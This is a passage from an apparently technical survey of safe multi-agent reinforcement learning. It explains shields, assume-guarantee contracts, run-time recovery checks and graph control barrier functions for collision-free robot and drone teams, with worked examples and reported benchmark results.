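Each pass removes the states from which the environment can force the game out of the remaining set. When the passes end, the remaining set is the winning region $W$, where the shield always has an action that keeps the game in $W$. The shield allows all such actions and no others. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, call this the most permissive shield because every other correct shield allows only some of these actions.

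For example, suppose a robot drives towards a wall at up to 3 cells per step and can change its speed by at most 1 per step. Its state is (free cells ahead, speed). The first pass removes (0, 2), (0, 3) and (1, 3), because the robot hits the wall on the next step even if it slows down. The second pass removes (2, 3), because slowing to 2 uses up both free cells and leads to (0, 2), which the first pass removed. The third pass removes nothing. The program has found the braking distances (1 cell at speed 2 and 3 cells at speed 3) without being given a formula for them.

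When the agents propose a joint action outside the allowed set, the shield replaces it with an allowed one, changing as few agents' actions as possible. Each agent whose action changed receives a penalty, which helps the policy learn to avoid such proposals. The shield deals only with actions, so it works with any learning algorithm.

### One shield for the whole group

Suppose robots move on a grid of 100 cells and each has five possible actions. A central shield must specify which joint actions are allowed in every joint position. The figures in the table are for a hypothetical program that checks a million combinations of joint position and joint action per second and stores one bit for each.

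| Robots | Joint positions | Combinations with joint actions | Time for one pass | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 250,000 | 0.25 seconds | 31 kilobytes |
| 3 | 10⁶ | 1.25 × 10⁸ | 2 minutes | 16 megabytes |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 6.25 × 10¹⁰ | 17 hours | 7.8 gigabytes |
| 6 | 10¹² | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 495 years | 2 petabytes |

Real solvers can store sets of states more compactly than this, but ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute centralized shields for more than two agents on their grid maps.

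Central shields worked well with two agents. The table gives their results after 1,000 training episodes, averaged over ten runs, for CQ-learning, in which agents act independently until they detect a conflict. The last column is for factored shields, which divide the grid into regions.

| Map | Collisions, no shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, central shield | Reward, factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
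| ISR | 0.4 | 89.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Pentagon | 0.2 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 84.9 |
| MIT | 0.9 | 30.4 | 73.9 | 38.0 |
| SUNY | 0.3 | 84.8 | 88.4 | 83.8 |

Both types of shield prevented every collision. The central shield also raised the reward on three of the four maps, perhaps because unsafe actions can destabilise learning. Larger collision penalties did not have the same effect. With independent Q-learning, a simpler algorithm, some collisions persisted, and on two maps the agents stopped trying to reach their targets.

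### Shields for parts of the space

In the factored approach, each shield covers one fixed region, such as a block of 3 × 3 cells, and handles whichever agents are there. Each robot is either in one of the nine cells or outside the block, so four robots have 10⁴ joint positions per block instead of 10⁸ on the whole grid.

To cross between regions, a robot needs permission to leave from one shield and permission to join from the other. Without both, it carries out a default action, such as staying where it is. Because a robot may fail to leave, the shields do not let another robot into its cell too early. The split is sound if the default action is always safe and no region ever holds more agents than its shield can handle. Robots that need several steps to brake would require a different default action.

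This arrangement forbids some harmless moves. Two robots in a line cannot advance across a border together, because the one behind has to wait until the other has left. On all four maps, agents took more steps with factored shields than with a central one. Xiao, Lyu and Dolan criticise this in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), describing agents that get stuck at borders even though their moves would be safe.

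Factored shields extended the guarantee to four agents. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues trained MADDPG on two navigation tasks for 20,000 episodes. Without shields, the agents collided about 207 times during training on one task and 14,419 times on the other, called "antipodal", which resembles the drone swap. With shields of 5 × 5 cells, they had no collisions, but the reward on the antipodal task was lower. Every shield in the paper took less than two minutes to compute on an Intel i5 processor.

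Brorholt and colleagues object that factoring saves much only if few agents ever interact. If nine robots may gather in one 3 × 3 block, the block's shield has to cover up to 10⁹ combinations of cells, which is more than there are for four robots on the whole grid.

Xiao and colleagues instead let the shields of nearby agents merge and separate as the agents move. According to Brorholt and colleagues, these dynamic shields do not guarantee lasting safety because they check only a fixed number of steps ahead. In the wall example, a shield that checks one step ahead would accept the state (2, 3) because the robot can slow to speed 2 without hitting the wall in that step, but the robot would then hit the wall in the next step.

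### Separate permissions without communication

A central or factored shield has to check several agents' proposed actions before any of them moves, so the agents must communicate. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, removed this need by giving each agent its own set of allowed actions. The sets are chosen so that every combination of the agents' allowed actions is safe.

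*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a method that takes a central shield and picks one safe joint action for each situation. It then adds actions to each agent's set, one at a time, as long as all combinations remain safe and each agent can still work out the shield's next state from its own observations.

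The two drones at the narrow gap have three safe joint actions: both wait, only drone 1 goes, or only drone 2 goes. If both drones' sets contained "go", the drones could collide, so only one set may contain it, and the shield needlessly forbids one of the three safe joint actions. If ten drones share a gap that one can pass at a time, there are 11 safe joint actions, and separate sets can preserve only two of them. The shield can let a different drone go in another situation, but the drones cannot decide among themselves who goes.

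Melcer (2024) reports that agents with shields had no collisions in grid worlds during training or evaluation, including in a task with momentum, while agents without shields had thousands during training. In several tasks, agents with decentralised shields performed about as well as agents with a central one. However, the method starts from a central shield, so it does not reduce the time needed to compute one.

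Multi-agent shields originally required all agents to observe the same information. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) covers agents whose observations differ. Such agents may also need to remember what they saw earlier, which many local shields do not allow. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes safe group behaviour in a formal language with choices and repetition, so that local shields can account for this history. In its tests, the best combinations of policy and shield reached the most targets without any collisions.

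### Turning a global rule into local obligations

Brorholt and colleagues compute a small shield for each agent, using only the variables that the agent observes, instead of one central shield. Their main example is a platoon of ten cars. A random process drives the front car, and agents drive the other nine. Once per second, each agent brakes, coasts or accelerates, changing its speed by at most 2 metres per second. Speeds range from −10 to 20 metres per second. Each agent observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. The gap must stay above 0 and below 200 metres.

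If speeds are measured in steps of 2 metres per second and gaps in whole metres, each follower has about 51,000 local states (16 × 16 × 200). A central shield would have to cover about 164 million states for three cars and about 6 × 10³² for ten.

For most cars, no local shield can on its own keep the gap to the car ahead within the limits. If the car behind crashes into a car, both are damaged and stop, and the car that was hit can no longer control the gap ahead of it. Each car's shield therefore assumes that the car behind will not crash into it, which the shield of the car behind guarantees.

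This is a case of assume-guarantee reasoning. Number the agents from 1 to $n$, starting at the back of the platoon, and give each agent $i$ an obligation $\varphi_i$, chosen so that all the obligations together imply the global rule. Agent $i$ may assume only the obligations of agents with lower numbers. If $\langle A\rangle\, i\, \langle G\rangle$ means that agent $i$'s shield guarantees $G$ as long as $A$ holds, the proof rule is

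$$\frac{\langle \text{true}\rangle\, 1\, \langle\varphi_1\rangle \qquad \langle\varphi_1\rangle\, 2\, \langle\varphi_2\rangle \qquad \cdots \qquad \langle\varphi_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \varphi_{n-1}\rangle\, n\, \langle\varphi_n\rangle}{\varphi_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \varphi_n \text{ holds in every run of the shielded group}}$$

The argument for it goes from one agent to the next:

1. Agent 1's shield enforces $\varphi_1$ whatever the others do, so $\varphi_1$ holds in every run.
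2. Agent 2's shield enforces $\varphi_2$ in every run in which $\varphi_1$ holds. By step 1, these are all the runs.
3. Agent 3's shield may rely on both $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$, and the same argument continues up to agent $n$.

Agent 2's shield accounts for every action of agent 1 that is compatible with $\varphi_1$. Agent 1 may in practice have fewer choices, because its own shield has limited information and may be stricter. The proof still holds, since removing possible behaviour cannot create a new unsafe run.

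The proof also has to account for what an agent cannot see, so an observation counts as safe only if every full state that matches it is safe. If drone 1 sees only its own position, the observation "drone 1 is in the gap" counts as unsafe, because drone 2 might be there too.

### Why assumptions must not run in a circle

Suppose each drone at the gap must avoid a collision, and the program computes each drone's shield by assuming that the other drone will meet this obligation. For drone 1's shield, the program removes the case in which both drones go, since drone 2's obligation seems to rule it out. Going is safe in all remaining cases, so drone 1's shield allows it. Drone 2's shield allows it for the same reason, so both drones can go and collide.

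Each guarantee was conditional on the other, and both failed in the collision. "A implies B" and "B implies A" are both true when A and B are both false, so the two implications do not prove either A or B.

With a fixed order, drone 1's shield cannot assume anything about drone 2. It makes drone 1 wait whenever drone 2 might enter the gap, so drone 2's shield can safely let drone 2 go or wait. The order prevents the collision but always gives drone 2 priority.

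### From hours to seconds

For three cars and a maximum gap of 50 metres, Brorholt and colleagues computed a central shield in 78 minutes and the corresponding local shields in 3 seconds. With the full limit of 200 metres, they stopped the central computation after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. A local shield for the full limit took 6.5 seconds to compute, and all nine followers in the ten-car platoon could use a copy of it. Adding more followers would require no new computation.

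They also tested a chemical plant with ten production units. Each agent controls the flow into its tank but not out of it, and sees only the tank's volume and a shared timer. No tank may overflow, and the two that supply consumers may not run empty. The agents have about 3.5 billion joint actions, but computing the local shields took less than a second. The guarantees follow the flow of material, so units near the end of the network can assume that their suppliers will not run out.

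The speed in both examples depends on each obligation involving only a few variables and on the agents having a natural order. Drones in open space lack both. If a designer ranked them arbitrarily, the first drone would have to avoid all the others whatever they did, which can be impossible in a crowd. Brorholt and colleagues describe finding suitable obligations as an art and leave automating it to future work.

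Local shields also forbid some moves that would be safe with coordination. Suppose two cars travel at 20 metres per second. If the follower coasts for one second while the car ahead begins to brake, and both then brake down to −10 metres per second, the gap shrinks by 30 metres, so the follower's shield can let it coast only if the gap is larger than 30 metres. A central shield could let two neighbouring followers coast together with a gap of 1 metre, because it would control both.

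Brorholt and colleagues trained the agents one at a time using cascading learning, in which each agent learns only after the agents that affect its observations have finished. In the platoon, training starts at the front, the opposite of the order used for the guarantees, since the shields already prevent crashes from behind. The cost of an episode is the sum of all gaps over 100 seconds.

| Method for ten cars | Cost | Safe by construction |
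|---|---|---|
| Random actions with shields | 71,871 | Yes |
| Cascading learning with shields | 26,435 | Yes |
| Best policy from MAPPO, a standard multi-agent algorithm | 16,854 | No |

A central policy with shields did little better than random actions. The cost of cascading learning corresponds to an average gap of about 29 metres, and that of the best MAPPO policy to at most 19 metres. The best MAPPO policy kept a shorter gap by risking crashes, and crash penalties made most other MAPPO runs much worse. In the chemical plant, cascading learning reached a cost of 172, compared with 291 for MAPPO and 292 for a central policy with shields, so safety did not reduce performance there.

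### Contracts checked as a whole

Adalat and colleagues show that agents can safely rely on one another in a circle if a program checks all their obligations together. They call a set of obligations, one per agent, a contract. The check has four steps:

1. Make sure that the obligations together imply the global rule.
2. Translate each obligation into an automaton, and combine all the automata with the model of the environment.
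3. Remove states in repeated passes, as in the ordinary game. Keep a state only if every agent has a non-empty set of actions such that all combinations lead to states that remain.
4. Accept the contract if the starting state remains.

The group then begins in the remaining set, and every allowed combination of actions keeps it there. The faulty shields at the gap would fail in step 3 because they allow both drones to go at once. If the contract requires drone 2 to wait, drone 1 may go.

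A search program prepares a library of accepted contracts before training. During training, a selection algorithm uses one contract for a few episodes, records the return, then chooses which to use next. It switches only between episodes, so the guarantee holds throughout.

Adalat and colleagues tested the method on six benchmarks with two or three learning agents each. The search considered up to 12,001 contracts per benchmark and accepted up to 390. On three benchmarks, the agents had no valid shields for the global rule if each had to be safe whatever the others did. In one of these, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through and must always have a way back. Without a contract, conservative local rules keep the runner away from the doors, but a contract that obliges the other two to stay on their plates lets it through.

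On the benchmarks where ordinary decentralised shields were possible, contracts improved the reward and brought it closer to that of a shielded central controller. Adalat and colleagues combined both kinds of shield with two learning algorithms, independent PPO and independent Q-learning. On those benchmarks, training took 0.50 to 1.04 hours with contracts and 0.52 to 1.06 hours with ordinary shields, excluding the time to build the library.

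Step 2 uses the joint state of the whole group, which brings back the exponential growth that Brorholt and colleagues avoided. The platoon in these tests had two followers, speeds up to 2 and gaps up to 20, instead of nine followers, speeds up to 20 and gaps up to 200. Adalat and colleagues prove that the library contains the best safe policy if one of its contracts permits that policy, but not that the search or the learning algorithm will find it.

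### Checking for recovery at run time

A shield can also do its checking during operation and consider only the state the group is about to enter. Zhang, Bastani and Kumar (2019), in *MAMPS*, pair each agent's learned policy with a backup controller that brakes as hard as possible. A state is recoverable if the backup controllers can bring all agents to a stop without a collision. Before each step, the algorithm

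1. predicts the state that would follow if every agent used its learned policy;
2. simulates braking from that state;
3. switches the agents that would not stop safely to their backup controllers, and repeats the check, because an agent that brakes may now be in another agent's way;
4. acts once the predicted state is recoverable for everyone, or makes all agents brake if no further switch helps.

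A group that starts in a recoverable state can always brake safely as a last resort. There is a safe way to stop from any recoverable state, and after one step of braking the rest of that manoeuvre is still available, so the group stays in a recoverable state.

Testing every choice of who should brake would require $2^N$ simulations for $N$ agents. MAMPS needs at most $N+1$, because each unsuccessful check switches at least one more agent to braking. Each simulation in the experiments lasts up to 120 steps, so with 100 agents, the worst case is about 60 million distance checks per decision. At 100 million checks per second, this would take 0.6 seconds, while a time step in the experiments lasts 0.025 seconds. A central program also has to know every agent's state and policy.

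Zhang and colleagues tested MAMPS on 500 simulated episodes with three or four agents and as many obstacles. With four agents and four obstacles, the learned policy alone kept agents safe less than half the time, although its reward included a collision penalty. With MAMPS they were always safe. Three agents reached their goals almost as often with MAMPS as without it, but four agents reached theirs much less often, probably because they braked for one another more. Under a simpler shield that makes every agent brake whenever one is at risk, the success rate was often only about a tenth of that with MAMPS.

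The method forbids any state in which braking would fail, even if an agent could swerve to safety. It also needs a backup that remains safe indefinitely. A robot on the ground can stand still, but a fixed-wing aircraft would need another manoeuvre, such as circling.

### A proof about a model

All these guarantees are proved for a model, and a real robot may behave differently from it. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues argue that the model can be coarse as long as it captures what could violate the rule. For a search-and-rescue mission, they suggest that low-resolution satellite images might be enough to build a shield, while the robots learn the details of the terrain themselves.

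This kind of shield also does not depend on the model's probabilities being correct. Brorholt and colleagues replace the probabilities in their model with possibilities, so the proof covers every event the model allows, however unlikely. The guarantee can still fail if the model leaves out a possible event.

Designers can add more events for extra safety, but this makes the shield more restrictive. At speed 3, the robot needs 6 free cells instead of 3 if its brakes can fail for one step. If they can fail at every step, no distance is enough. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* describes earlier work on probabilistic shields, which instead keep the chance of a violation within a stated bound. These shields can tolerate rare failures, but they need correct probabilities.

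Continuous movement is another problem. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues rounded positions in their navigation tasks to multiples of 0.1, and Adalat and colleagues require a finite model that is exact for the rules in question. If space is divided into 1-metre cells, two drones in neighbouring cells can almost touch at the border, so a rule against sharing a cell does not keep them a metre apart. Requiring an empty cell between them would ensure that distance, but fewer drones would fit into the same space. MAMPS and filters built on barrier functions work directly with continuous positions but still need a model of how the agents move.

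In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis learn a shield without being given a model or a safety rule. This means shields can be used in more environments, but the designer no longer has an independent rule to check the learned shield against.

Operators can test the shield's model of the robots' dynamics separately from the policy by recording each movement of the real robots and checking whether the model allows it. If a robot makes a movement that the model rules out, the safety proof does not apply, even if nothing has collided. Even a long record of movements that fit the model does not prove it correct, but it is evidence about the dynamics that remains useful when the policy changes.

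## Barrier functions that certify each agent's neighbourhood

A control barrier function works with continuous positions, whereas a shield divides space into cells and lists the allowed actions for each situation. The function assigns every state a number $h(x)$ that is zero or positive in a region the agents must not leave, and it limits how fast $h$ may fall near the edge of that region. For a group, $h$ can depend on only one agent and its neighbours, so the same function can be used for groups of any size.

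### The barrier condition and the safety filter

Suppose the state changes as $\dot x = F(x,u)$, where the action $u$ comes from a set $\mathcal U$ of actions that the motors can deliver. A continuously differentiable function $h$ is a control barrier function if, at every state,

$$\sup_{u \in \mathcal U}\left[\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}F(x,u) + \alpha\,h(x)\right] \ge 0.$$

The first term is $\dot h$, the rate at which $h$ changes. The constant $\alpha > 0$ sets how fast $h$ may fall. (The general definition replaces $\alpha h$ by any strictly increasing function of $h$ that is zero at zero.) If the agents always choose an action with $\dot h \ge -\alpha h$, then

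$$h(x(t)) \ge h(x(0))\,e^{-\alpha t},$$

so a value that starts positive stays positive. If $h$ is also negative in every collision state, the agents never collide, which is all-time safety.

A safety filter applies this condition to the actions of another controller. That controller may be a learned policy or a simple rule that heads straight for the goal, and it proposes an action $u_i^{\text{nom}}$ for each agent. The filter then solves

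$$\min_{u}\; \sum_i \|u_i - u_i^{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad u_i \in \mathcal U,\quad \dot h_k(x,u) \ge -\alpha\,h_k(x) \text{ for every barrier function } h_k.$$

The filter leaves proposed actions unchanged if they already satisfy the conditions. For many vehicles, the action enters the law of motion linearly, as in $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$. The conditions are then linear in $u$, and the filter is a quadratic program. A computer can solve a small quadratic program quickly, but a central filter for a large group requires a large one. Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) reached their computing limits with a central filter at 32 agents in *GCBF+*.

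### Two agents on a line

Zhang and colleagues compare their learned method with a hand-written barrier function, the squared distance between two agents minus the square of the minimum allowed distance. Each agent has a radius of 0.05, so the centres must stay more than 0.1 apart, and the function is $h = d^2 - 0.01$, where $d$ is the distance between the centres.

If two agents that can set their velocities directly are 0.2 apart on a line, then $h = 0.04 - 0.01 = 0.03$. If they approach each other at a combined speed $v$, $h$ changes at a rate of $-2dv = -0.4v$. The barrier condition becomes $0.4v \le 0.03\alpha$, or $v \le 0.075\alpha$.

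| $\alpha$ | Combined speed allowed at distance 0.2 | Each agent's half | Shortest time to get from 0.2 to 0.11 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0075 per second | 0.00375 | 27 seconds |
| 1 | 0.075 per second | 0.0375 | 2.7 seconds |

Both settings prevent a collision, but the smaller $\alpha$ makes the agents move slowly while they still have plenty of room. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, filters with $\alpha$ = 0.1 kept about as many agents safe as the learned method did, but many agents did not reach their goals.

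The halves in the table apply to the decentralised version, in which each agent solves its own small program and satisfies half of the condition. The two halves add up to the full condition, so neither agent needs to know what the other is about to do. The split can be unnecessarily strict. If agent 2 moves away at 0.1 per second and $\alpha$ = 1, a central filter lets agent 1 follow at up to 0.175, but its half of the condition limits it to 0.0375. The split also relies on the other agent satisfying its half. If agent 2 doesn't and approaches at 0.1, the combined speed can reach 0.1375, almost twice the limit. Obstacles don't satisfy any of the condition, so an agent has to satisfy all of it when avoiding them.

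### When the motors reach their limits

Real drones change their velocity by accelerating. The rate of change of $d^2 - 0.01$ depends on velocity but not on acceleration, so at any given moment the filter has nothing to adjust. The usual remedy is a higher-order barrier function. With $h_0 = d^2 - 0.01$, it takes

$$h = \dot h_0 + \alpha_0 h_0.$$

In their simplest model with acceleration, Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha_0 = 10$. For the two agents 0.2 apart, this gives $h = 0.3 - 0.4v$, which is non-negative when their combined speed $v$ is at most 0.75.

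Suppose each agent can brake at 1 per second squared. Together they need a distance of 0.75²/4 = 0.14 to stop, but only 0.1 is left, so $h$ counts the state as safe even though a collision is inevitable. The barrier condition requires a combined deceleration of about 4.7, and the motors can provide only 2. Because no available action satisfies the condition, $h$ is not a valid control barrier function for these motors. Zhang and colleagues observed the same problem in their tests, where decentralised filters with $\alpha$ = 1 became unsafe as the controls reached their limits.

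A better function takes braking distance into account:

$$h = \sqrt{4\,u_{\max}(d - 0.1)} - v,$$

where $u_{\max}$ is each agent's greatest acceleration. With $u_{\max}$ = 1 and $d$ = 0.2, the speed limit is 0.63, from which the two agents can stop in exactly 0.1. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that uses this function and makes an agent brake as hard as it can whenever its program has no solution. The share of safe agents was close to 100%, but the frequent braking kept many from their goals. They suspect that the remaining collisions came from simulating in discrete time steps, since the safety proof for this filter assumes continuous time.

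### Conditions that contradict one another

Each pair of agents adds a condition, and an agent with several neighbours has to satisfy all of its conditions with one action. If three drones are on a line, 0.2 apart, with the middle one at rest and the outer two flying towards it at 0.75, the higher-order function above requires a relative acceleration of 4.7 for each pair, of which each drone must supply half. The middle drone then has to accelerate at 2.34 or more to the left to satisfy one condition and to the right to satisfy the other, which is impossible however strong its motors are.

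A central filter could solve this case by leaving the middle drone alone and making the outer two brake at 4.7, but with motors limited to 1, it has no solution either. A drone in a crowd may have ten neighbours but only two or three directions in which to accelerate, so such contradictions are hard to rule out by hand. Zhang and colleagues note that most barrier methods for groups work pair by pair and share this weakness.

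### One function for a neighbourhood

The graph control barrier function of Zhang and colleagues gives each agent one value for its whole neighbourhood. Its inputs are the agent's own state and the states of everything within a sensing radius $R$, including the points where the agent's laser rays hit obstacles. Every agent uses the same function $h$. If $\mathcal N_i$ is agent $i$'s neighbourhood, including itself, the condition for every agent $i$ is

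$$\sum_{j \in \mathcal N_i} \frac{\partial h}{\partial x_j}\big(f(x_j) + g(x_j)u_j\big) + \alpha\,h(x_{\mathcal N_i}) \ge 0.$$

The sum includes the neighbours' actions $u_j$, so agents share the burden in whatever way the function and the policy allow, without fixed halves.

$h$ could jump when neighbours enter or leave an agent's range. If an agent has $h$ = 0.03 and a newcomer at the edge of its range subtracts 0.05, $h$ drops at once to −0.02, although no agent has broken the condition. The definition therefore requires that an agent at distance $R$ has no effect on $h$ or its gradient. For example, $h$ could weight each neighbour by $(1 - d^2/R^2)^2$. With $R$ = 0.5, this weight is 0.56 at distance 0.25 and 0.04 at 0.45, and both the weight and its slope are zero at 0.5. A weight of $1 - d/R$ would also reach zero at $R$, but its slope would change abruptly there, and so would $\dot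 h$.

In practice, Zhang and colleagues use a graph network to learn the weights. They found that the weights approached zero near the sensing radius even though no term in the training loss enforced this. The network computes the weights with a softmax, which always returns positive numbers, so they never reach exactly zero and the requirement holds only approximately.

### The theorem for groups of any size

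Zhang and colleagues prove that one such function can certify a group of any size. The argument has four steps:

1. Divide time into intervals during which no agent's set of neighbours changes.
2. Within an interval, the barrier condition keeps every agent's $h$ at zero or above, as in the ordinary proof.
3. When a neighbour enters or leaves, it does so at distance $R$, where it has no effect on $h$ or its gradient. Each value therefore passes through the change without a jump.
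4. By induction, all the values stay at zero or above in every later interval, so no agents collide.

In step 3, $h$ takes a list of fixed length, so Zhang and colleagues make the list long enough for the largest number of neighbours that can fit within $R$ without colliding. It can therefore overflow only if agents have already collided. For $R$ = 0.5, agents of radius 0.05 and no obstacles, comparing areas on a plane shows that at most 121 agents can fit, including the one in the middle. In a group of a thousand agents, the same function produces all thousand values that must stay non-negative.

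The theorem assumes the following:

- All agents obey the same known law of motion, in which $f$ and $g$ are locally Lipschitz (they do not change abruptly with the state).
- $h$ has the required behaviour at the sensing radius and satisfies the barrier condition at every joint state, with actions that the motors can deliver.
- For every group size, no agent is in a collision when all the values of $h$ are zero or above.
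- Every agent starts with $h \ge 0$.
- The agents' actions are locally Lipschitz too and satisfy the condition for all agents at every instant, not only at time steps.

The setup also requires a sensing radius $R$ large enough that a safe action still exists when an obstacle comes into view. The earlier formula for two agents that brake at rate $a$ limits their speed to 0.63 when $a$ = 1 and $R$ = 0.5, before allowing for reaction time.

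Checking the second assumption requires a larger neighbourhood than $h$ uses. Agent $i$'s condition contains its neighbours' actions, which depend on those neighbours' own neighbours, up to $2R$ from agent $i$. On a plane without obstacles, at most 441 agents fit in that area without a collision. In principle, a complete check of groups of up to 441 agents would therefore cover every larger group as well, but 441 agents are far too many for an exhaustive check.

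### Training against the filtered controller

Zhang and colleagues train one network for $h$ and another for the policy. Writing $[z]_+$ for the larger of $z$ and 0, the loss for the barrier network is

$$0.2\sum_{\text{all samples}} [\varepsilon - \dot h - \alpha h]_+ \;+ \sum_{\text{safe samples}} [\varepsilon - h]_+ \;+ \sum_{\text{unsafe samples}} [\varepsilon + h]_+ ,$$

with a margin $\varepsilon$ of 0.02. The first sum penalises breaches of the barrier condition. The other two push $h$ above zero at safe samples and below zero at unsafe ones.

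The program labels a sample unsafe if the agent is in a collision. It labels a sample safe only if the agent stays clear throughout a simulation of the latest policy for $T$ more steps, since an agent that hasn't collided yet may be moving too fast to stop. Samples that meet neither test get no label. In most of the experiments $T$ was 32, or about one second of flight. When Zhang and colleagues reduced $T$ to 4, the safety rate fell, because many states in which a collision was already unavoidable were labelled safe.

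The policy has its own loss, which in an earlier version of the method measured how far the policy's action was from the nominal controller's. Suppose the nominal controllers of the two agents on the line would have them approach at a combined speed of 0.5, but the barrier condition allows only 0.075. One loss then pulls the policy towards 0.5 and the other towards 0.075, and the result depends on their weights. A small weight on the nominal action made the policy too conservative, and a large one made it unsafe.

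GCBF+ instead trains the policy to imitate the output of the safety filter, a central quadratic program applied to the nominal action using the latest version of $h$. In the example, both losses can then reach zero at 0.075. Solving the program requires the states of all the agents, but only during training. Afterwards, each agent runs the policy network on its own neighbourhood without solving a program. Early in training the program may have no solution, so GCBF+ allows it to violate the conditions at a high penalty. Training with eight agents took about three hours on one graphics card.

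Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method has no trade-off between safety and reaching goals, which is plausible for the training loss but not for the task as a whole. The filter chooses the safe action closest to that of a nominal controller, which flies each drone straight at its goal. When four drones meet at the centre of the square, that action may be to hover there. Zhang and colleagues report that fewer agents reached their goals as the space became more crowded, probably because the nominal controller cannot resolve deadlocks.

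### A candidate checked on samples

The theorem applies to functions that satisfy the barrier condition everywhere. Training shows at most that a network satisfies this condition at the sampled states, with $\dot h$ estimated from the change in $h$ over one time step and safety judged over about a second. The trained network is only a candidate barrier function until someone proves that the condition holds at all other states.

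If a million independent samples contain no breach, the probability of a breach is at most about three in a million, at 95% confidence. But the largest test that Zhang and colleagues ran, with 1,024 agents and 4,096 time steps, evaluates the condition about 4.2 million times. At three breaches per million evaluations, a run could still average about 13 breaches. A breach only means that $h$ fell faster than allowed, so it doesn't always cause a collision, but a single breach voids the proof.

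The samples also have to resemble the states the agents will encounter in use. In two dimensions, Zhang and colleagues trained with eight agents in a square of side 4, where a randomly placed agent has an average of about 0.3 others within sensing range. With 1,024 agents in a square of side 8, the average is about 12. A sample from the smaller group therefore provides little evidence about the neighbourhoods typical of the larger one, even though the theorem covers both.

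A formal check would have to cover all states. For an agent moving in two dimensions with ten neighbours, the positions and velocities make up 44 variables, so a grid with only ten values per variable has 10⁴⁴ points. Methods that analyse the network directly avoid the grid, but the number of cases they must check can grow similarly fast. The barrier network has 1,280 hidden units for each link to a neighbour and 512 more after it combines the links, or 13,312 for ten neighbours. If these are rectified linear units, a common type that is either on or off, an exact method may in the worst case have to consider a huge number of on-off patterns. The neighbours' policy networks are also part of the condition and add more units.

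Zhang and colleagues point out that verifying neural networks is NP-complete and call formal verification of their method "difficult, if not impossible". NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so verification could still succeed with a small network or a few neighbours. But *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes methods with learned barrier functions as generally lacking formal guarantees.

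### Constraints at every state

GCBF+ imitates a filtered controller and does not learn from rewards. Li and Azizan, who objected to limits on average cost, combine reward learning with a constraint that must hold at every state. They measure the safety of a joint policy $\pi$ by the worst constraint value on its future path, discounted by a factor $\gamma_h$ below 1:

$$V_h^\pi(x) = \min_{t \ge 0}\; \gamma_h^{\,t+1}\, h(x_t), \qquad x_0 = x.$$

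Here $h(x) \ge 0$ means only that the current state is allowed. States with $V_h^\pi \ge 0$ form a controlled invariant set, from which the policy $\pi$ never breaks the constraint.

To enlarge this set, the agents improve their actions one at a time, each accounting for the changes made before it. The number of options to compare in each state then grows only linearly with the number of agents. Li and Azizan prove that the process converges to a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can improve safety by changing its own policy alone.

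The safe set the algorithm finds may be smaller than the largest possible one. Suppose two drones carry a load towards a pillar and must pass it on the same side. Passing on the left gives a safety value of 0, passing on the right gives −1 because the gap is too narrow, and splitting up gives −2. If both plan to go right, neither can raise the value by switching alone, so the algorithm treats the state as unsafe even though going left together would be safe.

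Each agent keeps two policies. The safety policy finds the invariant set, and the task policy maximises reward inside it. There, an agent may choose only actions after which the safety policies could still keep the group safe. Outside the set, the agents follow their safety policies. The task policies converge to a generalised Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can raise the reward by changing its own policy within the shared constraint. The proof assumes deterministic motion and policies that see the full state, and its main version is for finite sets of states and actions. Each update takes little compute, but the number of joint states still grows exponentially with the number of agents.

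MADAC, the version for large problems, replaces the exact sets of allowed actions with a Lagrange multiplier for each agent, because the sets cannot be computed for continuous actions. It therefore loses the guarantee, though Li and Azizan report higher rewards and fewer violations than with earlier algorithms. Discounting also makes safe states hard to distinguish from unsafe ones. On a path that stays safe forever, $\gamma_h^{t+1}h(x_t)$ shrinks towards zero, so every permanently safe state has a value of exactly 0. With $\gamma_h$ = 0.99, a violation of −0.1 that happens 500 steps later gives −0.00065. A network that estimates these values has to distinguish the two by sign, and an error of 0.001 can reverse the sign. Adding a common extra term, $(1-\gamma_h)h(x)$, would give safe states a positive margin, but Li and Azizan leave it out for simplicity.

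### Barrier functions in discrete time

A policy acts in time steps, while the ordinary barrier condition concerns instants. At $\alpha$ = 1, the two agents on the line may approach at 0.075 per second. If they held that speed for two seconds before choosing again, they would cover 0.15 and collide, as the gap between them is only 0.1. A discrete barrier function limits the change from one step to the next:

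$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-a)\,h(x_t), \qquad 0 < a \le 1.$$

With $a = 0.5$, the agents must still be at least 0.158 apart after the next step, however long that step lasts. The condition does not constrain their distance between steps.

Zhang, So, Black and Fan introduced DGPPO in 2025. It combines a discrete graph barrier function with proximal policy optimisation, the reinforcement learning method on which MAPPO is based. Guo and colleagues credit DGPPO and GCBF+ with strong results and good coordination, but say that neither has a formal guarantee because both rely on learned networks. They also tested DGPPO, among other algorithms, against their own, and DGPPO's safety rate fell when they added agents to a map of fixed size.

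### Building in symmetry

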